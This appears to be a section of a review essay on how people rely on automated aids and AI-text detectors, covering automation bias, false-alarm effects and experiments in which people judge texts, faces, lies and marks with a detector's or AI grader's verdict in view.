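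This experiment compared steady reliability with varying reliability, so it doesn't directly show that a more accurate aid makes its failures harder to catch. But there is reason to expect this, because checking a more accurate aid turns up fewer errors. Suppose a teacher takes 20 minutes to check a flagged essay. If half of the flags are wrong, the teacher clears an innocent student every 40 minutes on average. If one flag in 100 is wrong, finding it takes about 33 hours, and most people would stop checking long before then.

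A more accurate detector can do less harm overall even when teachers check fewer of its flags. Suppose a poor detector wrongly flags ten students and the teacher checks 80% of flags, so two of the ten are not cleared. A good detector wrongly flags only one student, but the teacher now checks 10% of flags, so on average 0.9 students are not cleared. A school that looks only at the total will see an improvement and miss that a wrongly flagged student's chance of being cleared has fallen from 80% to 10%.

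In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the research on complacency and automation bias. They argued that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Both appear in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove them. In their model, a person who checks less without bad consequences learns that checking less is safe, and then checks even less. Noticing a failure interrupts this process, so the model predicts trouble where failures go unnoticed.

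### Why people stop looking

The simplest explanation is that people save effort. Once an aid has given an answer, finding another takes work and usually changes nothing. Skitka tested this by removing the need for that work. Seventy students imagined they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. In 18 versions of the story, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were and chose which engine to shut down. Most chose whichever source was more reliable, and the average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

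Skitka concluded that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, not because they looked and discounted what they saw. Encouragingly, this suggests that a teacher who already has a student's drafts open beside the flag would weigh the two sensibly. But the exercise listed the reliability of each source next to every question, and teachers have no such figure for a set of drafts.

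Attention probably matters as well, because complacency in the 1993 experiment appeared only when people had other work to do. But it's not clear that an aid frees attention for that work. Skitka's aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided ones and rated the session just as difficult.

People may also hand some of their responsibility to the machine. The more strongly Skitka's students agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", the more errors of both kinds they made (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66). But they answered that question after the session, and someone who had simply stopped watching the gauges might well describe it that way.

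Finally, some people look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulator and later asked them how they had made their decisions. The pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also discusses people who opened the information that contradicted an aid and followed the aid anyway. Saved effort can't explain these cases. For a flagged essay, the equivalent would be a teacher who opens the revision history, sees an ordinary pasted paragraph, and later recalls it as proof that a chatbot wrote the essay. A record of the teacher opening the history would not show whether the teacher had weighed it.

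### Compliance and reliance on silence

Everything so far concerns how accurate an aid is overall, but the kind of error also matters. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting as the alarm suggests when it sounds. Reliance on silence means treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. (Human-factors papers call the second one simply "reliance".)

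In theory, compliance with alarms and reliance on silence should be independent. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right. Reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, which for a detector is the share of unflagged items that are human-made. False alarms should then weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance on silence.

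Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied 32 students who tracked a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter of the students had no automated aid, and a quarter had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

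| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time when an alarm was right | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alarms followed | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |

As theory predicts, people whose aid missed some failures obeyed the alarm at once when it sounded and watched the gauge themselves when it was silent, so they accepted only 5% of the aid's misses. False alarms harmed performance more. People whose aid gave false alarms still followed most true alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond to them as people with the perfect aid, and they also followed 35% of the false ones. They detected failures less well than people with no aid.

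False alarms also made people rely less on the aid's silence. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even while the aid was silent, their tracking was worse than the perfect-aid group's, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that false alarms are conspicuous and people who notice them come to see the whole system as error-prone.

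Each group had only eight students, and each faulty aid made frequent errors of only one kind. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used more realistic aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red or green cue before each grid. Changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, people stopped relying on the green cues altogether, although 90% of those were right. When 95% of the red cues were right, they relied on the green ones again. The students learned after every grid whether they had been correct, so false alarms were no easier to discover than misses, and a difference in how noticeable the errors were can't fully explain the result.

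An editor who sees a detector flag a story that a human certainly wrote may therefore also stop trusting the detector when it clears a story. That would often be a mistake, because a false alarm doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses.

Students in the same experiment fell well short of the ideal ways of combining judgements. In the two groups with the more accurate cues, the students' own d′ was about 1 and the cue's was about 3, almost the same as for the reader and detector compared earlier. With the cue's help, the students reached 2.05 in the first block of trials and 2.39 in the second, so they would have done better by obeying the cue every time. Wiczorek and colleagues describe this as insufficient trust, or underreliance, although this kind of laboratory task is well known for producing overreliance.

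### Crying wolf

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore true ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this effect in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked the quality of its products. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of alarms that were right ranged from 10% to 90%. The base rate also changes when an AI detector is moved from one school to another.

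By the second half of the session, people responded to only 16% of alarms when 10% were right, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were right. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were right, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. This was reasonable because they had no way to check an alarm and lost as many points for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a true one, so ignoring alarms that were usually wrong gave the best score.

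Another 16 of the 35 followed some alarms and ignored others, although they had no way to tell which were true. In the group where 30% of alarms were right, the participants who did this followed 47% of them. That strategy gets about 51% of decisions right, compared with 70% for ignoring every alarm. A teacher who did the same would also be unfair, treating students with the same score differently for no reason.

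In the next three experiments, people could check an alarm against other data, and the cry wolf effect shrank dramatically regardless of how much effort a check took. Adding another task changed the result, so workload may matter more than the effort of any single check.

The cry wolf effect is sometimes absent in real workplaces. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers were already watching the traffic, often acted before the alert appeared, and used the alert as a backup to their own judgement. A teacher who knows a student's writing well may be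 able to use an AI-origin flag in a similar way, but an editor reading a stranger's submission lacks that knowledge of the writer's work.

Driving studies disagree about how many false alarms it takes to make drivers less responsive to warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning moved over more slowly than those who had received only true ones, and a second false warning made no further difference. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings from a system that gave false alarms as well as misses, whether or not it was highly reliable. That paper also cites simulator experiments in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. A single vivid error may make some people less responsive, but it doesn't reliably do so.

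### Predictions for AI-origin flags

These findings suggest that reviewers will come to disregard a detector that is often wrong, and to distrust its clean results as well as its flags. If a detector is almost always right, they are likely to follow it quickly and rarely catch its few errors. Heavy workloads are likely to make both problems worse, because a busy reviewer is less likely to check a flag before dismissing it or acting on it.

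The second prediction should apply to the best commercial detectors, which hardly ever flag unaided human writing. Industrial alarms, by contrast, usually produce many false alarms because designers set the thresholds very low to avoid missing a dangerous event (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*).

When students use humanizers, such a detector resembles the aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment that gave no false alarms but missed most failures. Participants acted on that aid's alarms instantly and kept checking for failures when it was silent, because the researchers had told them about the misses. Nobody tells a teacher which unflagged essays came from a humanizer, so a teacher may go on treating the absence of a flag as informative long after it has stopped being so.

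Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment bears most directly on the first prediction, and only partly supports it. Eighty students sorted products by the length of bars on a screen, with a d′ of about 1.8 when working alone. Half then got an aid with a d′ of 2.6, and the other half got one with a d′ of 1.05, which they should have ignored. Students trusted and followed the poor aid less than the good one, but those with the poor aid still followed it often enough to lower their d′ to 1.6, below their unaided level. Telling them after every decision whether they had been right did not change this result.

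Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, giving some weight even to bad advice and insisting on contributing something themselves even when the advice is good. If so, people will partly rely on a poor detector more often than they ignore it, and a teacher who says "I know it's unreliable, but I take it into account" may make worse decisions than one who never uses it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

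Laboratory participants usually find out whether they were right. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial. A teacher may never learn who wrote an essay, and what little feedback there is is one-sided. A confession confirms that a flag was right, but a denial doesn't prove it wrong, and the teacher hears nothing more about an AI-written essay that wasn't flagged. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, such feedback leads teachers to gradually stop checking, because they see the detector's successes and hardly any of its failures.

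But Wiczorek and Meyer's results show that missing feedback can also lead people to rely too little on a good aid. Students who used the good aid without feedback reached a d′ of only 2.0, not significantly better than working alone. With feedback, they reached 2.5, close to the aid's own 2.6. The students without feedback had already done 80 practice trials in which they learned the right answer each time, far more than any teacher gets. They rated their trust in the aid about as high as their confidence in themselves, although the aid was much more accurate. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't show whether missing feedback would lead more to overreliance or to underreliance in a school. Results without feedback also varied more from person to person, which suggests that teachers using the same detector will differ widely in how they treat its flags.

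Reviewers' reported trust may not help to predict how they will use an aid. Feedback changed how much the students used the aid without changing how much they said they trusted it. Those who trusted it more after practice relied more on its green cues but did not comply more with its red ones.

The other large difference is how easily people can check a message. Skitka's students could detect a wrong message by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and they knew that the gauge was never wrong. Authorship has no such gauge. The nearest equivalents are drafts and interviews, which a reviewer has to request, wait for and interpret. If people skip a check that takes a second, they have much more reason to skip an inquiry that takes an afternoon.

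Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while steering with the other hand, but a teacher usually has days to review an essay. Errors that came from looking at the wrong part of the screen should therefore be rarer with essays. The extra time helps less with omission errors. In the simulator, the needle went into the red whether or not the aid announced it, so an attentive student could still catch the event. An unflagged essay gives a teacher no comparable signal, so the extra days help only if the teacher already has a reason to look.

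## Experiments in which people judge with a detector's verdict in view

The alarm experiments used gauges, factory products and blurred grids of numbers, so following a wrong alarm never meant accusing an innocent person. A smaller group of studies comes closer to a reviewer's position, because participants judge a text, a face or a claim while seeing a computer's verdict. Two of these studies concern AI-made material. Three others concern lies, which are relevant because calling a statement a lie accuses its author of something, as calling an essay AI-written does.

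### How much weight people give an AI's estimate

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) paid students at the University of Osaka to estimate how much of a news article a person had written. Each student read 30 articles in Japanese. People wrote ten of them, GPT-2 wrote ten, and the other ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. After giving a first estimate, the student saw one piece of advice, from either another student or GPT-4 depending on the group, and could then revise the estimate.

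Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student first estimates that a person wrote 40% of an article, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60%. The student has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Staying at 40% would give 0, and adopting 80% would give 1. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, so it excludes cases of agreement, as do the measures of appropriate reliance described earlier.

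The original sessions, in 2023 and 2024, had 87 students. Another 133 took part in 2025, when Fu and Hanaki repeated the GPT-4 condition and added advice from university linguists. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average gap in percentage points between the advice and the truth. Advice that was always 50% would score about 60.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
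|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 0.592 | 72.1 |
| Other students | 2023–24 | 0.326 | 71.9 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.551 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.505 | 72.2 |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.322 | 71.6 |

Students gave advice from GPT-4 almost twice the weight they gave advice from each other, although both were about equally accurate. The best way to combine two equally accurate estimates is to average them, provided neither is consistently too high or too low. By that standard, the students gave each other's advice far too little weight and GPT-4's slightly too much, so the AI label moved them closer to the best weighting.

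Students gave the most weight to the linguists' advice in 2025, though it was the least accurate. Fu and Hanaki decline to compare the linguists' accuracy with that of the other sources because the linguists were not paid to be accurate. The students did not know this, and they seem to have responded to the linguists' standing. They also relied more on a human or AI source if they believed that kind of source would do better at the task. Using ChatGPT often in daily life made no difference to their reliance.

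The weight students gave to GPT-4's advice fell from 0.592 to 0.505 between the two rounds of sessions. In both rounds the advice came from the same stored set of answers, so its quality can't explain the drop. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had shifted by 2025, which is plausible, but the share of students who expected AI to do better did not differ detectably between the rounds. The researchers had also moved the question about those beliefs from after the task to before it, and thinking about an adviser's ability may change how people treat its advice.

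Fu and Hanaki conclude that GPT-4's advice helped students more than their peers' advice did because it was better. That is hard to accept, since the two kinds of advice differed by 0.2 points in average accuracy, and students' final estimates averaged 73.4 with GPT-4's advice and 72.7 with their peers'. The paper has stronger evidence that the benefit depended on both the quality of the advice and how much weight students gave it. Good advice improved the estimates of students who relied on it heavily and did little for the others, but bad advice could also do the most harm to students who moved furthest towards the advice they received. Students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since on average they moved further towards more accurate advice.

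The prompt asked GPT-4 to rate how authentic each article was, from 0 for totally fake to 100 for totally real, and did not mention the share that a person had written. The students then read the rating as that share. The experiment therefore included a confusion between confidence and proportion that people can also make with detector scores. GPT-2's Japanese is also very different from what current models write, and GPT-4 is a general chatbot, not a purpose-built detector. The weights show how people treat an estimate that they believe comes from AI, but they are little evidence of how well people would do with a good commercial tool.

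### Telling people how often a detector is wrong

One way to help people who can't judge a detector's accuracy for themselves is to tell them how accurate it is. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, with 390 Americans who judged whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic. Each participant judged 32 faces with a detector said to have a 3% false positive rate and 32 with one said to have a 30% rate. Neither detector existed. In both rounds, the verdicts were right for exactly half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, so they carried no information.

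Half of the participants had first read two scenarios about harm from deepfakes, a fake kidnapping and a case of cyberbullying. The scenarios were meant to make deepfakes seem riskier, but these participants rated the risk at 4.78 out of 7, against 4.90 among those who had read nothing. The table therefore labels the groups by what they read. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the rise in the share of faces that people called synthetic when the verdict changed from "real" to "synthetic".

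| Group and stated false positive rate | Followed "synthetic" | Followed "real" | Effect of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios, 3% | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| No scenarios, 30% | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
| Scenarios, 3% | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
| Scenarios, 30% | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

People agreed with "real" verdicts more often than with "synthetic" ones in every row. Among those who had read no scenarios, the higher error rate reduced agreement with "synthetic" verdicts and increased agreement with "real" ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these participants expected a detector with many false alarms to miss few fakes, making its "real" verdicts more believable. But the last column suggests a simpler explanation in signal detection terms, that people who had heard about false positives raised their threshold for calling a face synthetic. They called fewer faces synthetic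 whatever the verdict was, and the verdict had about the same influence at both stated rates.

The group that had read the scenarios did the opposite and followed "synthetic" verdicts more often when the stated error rate was higher. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a preference for caution among people who feel at risk. Since the scenarios did not make anyone feel more at risk, that explanation has little support.

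Participants' average trust was below the midpoint for both detectors, at 3.75 out of 7 for the one with the 3% rate and 3.62 for the other, while their trust in other people averaged 5.34. Yet worthless verdicts from these detectors shifted answers by 26 points or more, and a person's stated trust did not significantly predict how often they followed the verdicts. A teacher's sincere statement that "I don't trust these tools" is therefore weak evidence that a score does not affect the teacher's decision.

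Participants received a muddled explanation of the error rates. The instructions defined a false positive correctly, but then explained the 30% rate by saying that 30 of every 100 photos identified as fake would actually be real. That is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate. Participants also read that the detector "rarely misclassifies real images as fake", even when the stated rate was 30%. If researchers who study the subject can confuse these two quantities, a school that prints a vendor's false positive rate beside each score should expect its teachers to confuse them too.

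A plainer disclosure, the number of picks the AI got right, worked better in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). The study gave 545 people five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. For each transcript, participants picked the contestant they believed was honest, saw an AI's pick, and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch, and the rest learned nothing about the AI's record.

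| AI's record | Switched, record hidden | Switched, record shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 right | 22% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 right | 24% | 17% |
| 3 of 5 right | 25% | 23% |

When people couldn't see the adviser's accuracy record, they switched answers about equally often whichever adviser they had. They expected it to be right about three times in five. The worst adviser lowered their accuracy by five percentage points, to 26%, but showing its record prevented that loss. The best adviser raised their accuracy by about ten points whether or not they saw its record, because the record matched what they had already assumed.

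Disclosing the AI's accuracy protected people from an adviser that was worse than they expected. Bhattacharya and colleagues didn't test an adviser that was better than expected, so their results can't show whether publishing a good record would persuade sceptics to use an accurate detector. Their participants were also told how the AI had performed on the same five transcripts they were judging. No reviewer will have that information, because a vendor's error rate comes from other people's texts. Even after hearing that the AI had got one in five right, which is worse than picking a contestant at random, people switched to its answer on 14% of the transcripts.

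### Accusing someone of lying

Unlike these participants, the judges in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) could harm someone by being wrong. The researchers asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and promised them a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. They trained a language model to tell the true statements from the false ones. Another 2,040 people each judged a single statement and earned 50 pence if they were right. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer the bonus.

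The algorithm was right 67% of the time, but it labelled 64% of statements as lies when only half were. It caught 81% of the lies and wrongly labelled 47% of the true statements as lies, so 63% of its "lie" verdicts were correct. Judges had to guess how reliable it was.

Each judge was randomly assigned to one of four conditions. In the baseline condition, there was no algorithm. In the forced condition, every judge saw the algorithm's verdict. In the choice condition, judges could buy the verdict for 5 pence. In the blocked condition, they could also ask to buy it, but those who did were refunded and told it was unavailable. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

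| Condition | Judges who accused | Liars accused | Truthful authors accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Forced | 30% | 37% | 24% |
| Blocked | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Choice | 32% | 33% | 31% |

Without help, judges accused only 19% of authors although they knew that half were lying, and their accusations were no more accurate than guesses. Accusations rose by more than half in both conditions that provided the algorithm. In the forced condition, nearly all of the additional accusations were against liars. In the choice condition, judges also accused more truthful authors, but each group judged only about 255 true statements, and the gap between 24% and 31% could be due to chance.

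Judges in the forced condition agreed with 87% of "truth" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts, which von Schenk and colleagues describe as a strong asymmetry. The "lie" verdicts still had the larger influence. Judges without an algorithm believed 81% of authors and accused 19%. A "truth" verdict lowered the share accused by about 6 points, to 13%, while a "lie" verdict raised it by about 21, to 40%. Agreement with "lie" verdicts was lower because judges made few accusations unaided, though it can look like resistance to accusing flags. Agreement rates alone can't separate a verdict's influence from what people would have said anyway, which is a problem in any study that lacks an unaided group, including Zhou and colleagues' study of faces.

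Ignoring a "lie" verdict could be reasonable. If the verdict is right 63% of the time, the odds of a lie are about 1.7 to 1. A judge who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie should want odds of at least 2 to 1, so should not accuse on the verdict alone. A judge who cared only about the 50 pence should have followed the algorithm every time and been right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for judges in the forced condition.

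### Requested and unrequested verdicts

In the choice condition, 31% of judges bought the verdict. Of those who got a "lie" verdict, 85% accused the author, compared with 40% in the forced condition. The forced condition included everyone, while the 85% covers only judges who wanted a verdict enough to pay for it, so the difference doesn't show that asking for a verdict makes people follow it.

This could explain the whole gap. Suppose 31% of the judges in the forced condition would have bought the verdict and accused 85% of the time when it was "lie", while the other 69% ignored it and accused 20% of the time, the rate among judges who declined to buy. Together they would accuse in 40% of cases (0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20%), which is the observed figure. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation for accusations overall. The match doesn't prove that the 69% ignored the verdict, but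 asking need not have had any effect of its own.

Judges who asked for a verdict accused 28% of the time in the blocked condition, where they didn't get one, and 58% of the time when they got one. Chance decided who got a verdict, so the 30-point difference is the algorithm's effect on people who want its help.

It is less clear whether people who request verdicts are also more inclined to accuse by nature. Judges who requested a verdict but did not receive one accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who never requested one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). In a sample of this size, that difference is too uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that people who request verdicts are not inherently more prone to accuse. The experiment also did not test the effect of asking directly, which would require giving unrequested verdicts to people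 whom the researchers knew to be uninterested.

Judges were more likely to buy the algorithm's verdict if they thought it was more accurate than they or the average person were, and less likely if they expected it to make many false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no difference. This is more consistent with wanting a better answer than with wanting something to blame, although judges gave these opinions at the end of the study, after deciding whether to buy.

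A teacher who pastes an essay into GPTZero has asked for a verdict, while one who opens Turnitin to check for plagiarism and finds an AI score has not. If teachers behave like the judges in the experiment, those who ask will usually act on an accusing result, and many of those who didn't ask will ignore it. The danger is greater for teachers who ask than it was for the judges, who each had one randomly chosen statement, because a teacher who checks only suspicious essays may also count the same evidence twice. Price may matter too, since many detectors are free to try, and von Schenk and colleagues point out that free verdicts might attract more users who feel less committed to following them.

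### Resisting confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people seemed less persuaded by a lie detector when it reported high confidence than when it reported a near tie, the opposite of what one would expect. The 373 participants each judged ten accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. An invented AI scored each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants used the same scale. Half were told that the AI was 54% accurate and half that it was 89% accurate, and the researchers set the scores to match.

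When the AI's score indicated a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's. When it indicated truth, they were 5 points closer to the lying end. The gap widened as the AI became more confident, but this doesn't mean that confidence made people less willing to follow the AI. If the AI's score goes from −15 to −45 and a participant's answer goes from −10 to −25, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 even though the participant has moved closer to the lying end. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 0 would also show the largest gap when the AI was most confident.

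A further analysis partly addresses this problem by measuring the size of the gap regardless of direction. The gap grew with the AI's confidence only when the AI indicated a lie, so people did treat accusations differently. But the study had no group that judged without seeing the AI's scores, so the result could come from the same reluctance to accuse that von Schenk and colleagues found at baseline. A safer description than the paper's title is that people discounted confident accusations, sometimes enough to reverse them.

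People did worse than the better AI because they discounted its scores. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true account would get a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The better AI scored 0.90 alone, and people who saw its scores scored 0.76. People with the worse AI scored 0.57, not significantly different from its own 0.54. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues cite, people who could overrule an algorithm that was 69% accurate brought accuracy down to chance.

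Overconfidence explains some of this. Participants who thought they were better than the AI departed further from it. Even those with the 89% accurate AI rated themselves slightly above it on average, although decades of research have found that unaided lie detection is close to chance. Telling people about the higher accuracy, with a single percentage on the screen, reduced the average gap on accusations only slightly, from 22 points to 17. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not test this case, in which the adviser is better than people assume.

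Participants had no financial stake in their answers, and the researchers did not describe any consequences for the people who wrote the accounts. The researchers excluded 120 of the 493 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. With those people included, the effect of confidence on accusations no longer depended significantly on the AI's accuracy. Reluctance to accept harsh verdicts may not extend to people whose jobs involve making harsh judgements, since Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes the opposite pattern in marking.

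### When people and detectors improve on each other

A 2022 study of deepfake videos by Groh and colleagues had a more encouraging result. As Fu and Hanaki summarise it, people who saw a detection model's prediction did better than people alone and better than the model. Deepfakes of that period gave viewers more clues than a paragraph about weekend plans does. Viewers can notice an unnatural mouth movement that a model may miss, so their judgments and the model's prediction drew on different evidence.

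In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors built from published research designs. On videos that volunteers recorded at home, individual people were right 78% of the time and individual detectors 54%. People tended to err by accepting fakes, and detectors by flagging real videos.

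Pooling all the ratings of each video, weighted by each person's accuracy, raised the human score on the home videos to 93%. Adding the detectors changed it to 92%. On a standard set of more polished videos, where the pooled detectors did far better than on the home videos, people and detectors combined scored 94%, compared with 89% for people and 87% for detectors. Combining helps most when people and detectors are both accurate and make different mistakes, as the formula for combined d′ predicts.

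No participant in this study saw a detector's verdict. The researchers combined the answers mathematically afterwards, which kept the human judgements independent. A reviewer who sees the flag first can't judge as independently. The calculation also used several people per video, whereas a school usually has one teacher per essay. Postiglione and colleagues cite Groh's study among work suggesting that people who see the verdict are vulnerable to misleading advice.

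### What decides whether an accusing flag gets through

Most people in these experiments started out strongly inclined to believe the author. An accusing verdict usually persuaded people who had asked for it, but often failed to persuade those who had not asked and those who thought they were better judges than the software. Stating the detector's accuracy mattered less than one might hope, because people assumed a middling accuracy when they had no figure and adjusted modestly when they got one.

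People gave an AI's estimate slightly more than half the weight in tasks where nobody stood accused, such as judging the Osaka news articles. This comparison only suggests that accusing someone causes the reluctance, because the tasks differ in many other ways. If it does, reviewers might resist a flag worded "Ask to see the drafts", which accuses nobody, less than one worded "98% AI", even if the same score triggers both.

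Reluctance to accuse protects innocent writers from false flags, but it also leads reviewers to disregard correct ones. In the forced condition of the lie detection experiment, judges made no accusation after 60% of "lie" verdicts, although most "lie" verdicts were right. Nothing in these results suggests that the people who declined to accuse had found better evidence. They mostly went back to believing the author, which is no better than obeying every flag as a way to tell correct flags from false ones.

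Participants in these experiments had only the text and the detector's verdict to examine. They could not interview the author, ask for drafts or check the file's history, and the Osaka laboratory also cut off internet access. The experiments therefore test how people weigh a verdict against their own impression, but can't show whether a flag stops people from looking for other evidence.

The stakes were also very small. A false accusation could lose anyone at most a £2 bonus, and the author was an anonymous stranger who would never complain. A teacher who accuses a student has to face that student, and perhaps the parents and an appeal panel. This could make teachers more reluctant to accuse than the judges were, or more eager to have a score to cite.

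Few participants had time to develop habits. Von Schenk and colleagues' judges saw one statement each, and the longest session covered 64 faces. Participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right, so they could not discover that a detector was unreliable or grow complacent about a good one over months of use. In the Osaka study, reliance on advice showed no trend over 30 articles. Fakes or lies made up about half of the material in most of these studies, a far higher share than many teachers or magazine editors would expect to see.

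The participants were students and members of online panels. One experiment involved linguists, but only as a source of advice for students. Teachers, editors and moderators know their writers or their genre, have seen many more examples, and answer to an institution for their decisions. Any of these differences could change how they treat a flag.

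## Evidence from teachers, schools and universities

Unlike those participants, teachers judge writing for a living, often know the writer, and have to face the student they accuse. The most direct study would give many teachers the same essays, add an AI-origin flag to some copies at random, and record what each teacher did next. Utrecht University's *Grading in the Age of AI* describes a similar project, with interviews, a survey and an experiment on how teachers respond when they suspect or learn that a student's work is AI-generated. For now, the evidence comes from an experiment on marking, a small test with planted papers, university records and teachers' own accounts.

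### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,339 working schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, a checklist showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

The suggested mark was always 5, which was always wrong. For 677 teachers, the student had four answers right and deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. For the other 662, the student had one answer right and deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers attributed the suggested mark at random to a colleague or to an AI grader. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

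| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 instead of 2 (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger (0.30 divided by 1.38), after adjusting for differences between the teachers such as subject, county and experience. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. Both differences are modest compared with the three-point error. On average, teachers corrected a little over half of a colleague's harsh error and a little under half of the AI's, although they only had to count to four to find the right mark. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers' own standards.

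For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect in either direction larger than the one on harsh marks. A direct comparison of the two cases found a significant difference, so the evidence that the label matters more for harsh marks is stronger than the evidence that it has no effect on lenient ones.

Goulas and colleagues then looked for the reason using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate opinion. After marking, teachers rated the source of the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and whether they understood its reasoning. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the opinions overlap and the researchers estimated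 each one separately. For lenient marks, teachers' lower opinion of the AI on all five measures was associated with firmer correction.

The paper proposes that teachers defer to a strict machine because it seems competent, but its account is contradictory. It says the gap is larger because the AI label raises perceived ability, yet it also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers also rated ability after deciding on the mark, and a teacher who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to think well of whoever suggested it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive, which seems right, and the finding about the marks doesn't depend on it.

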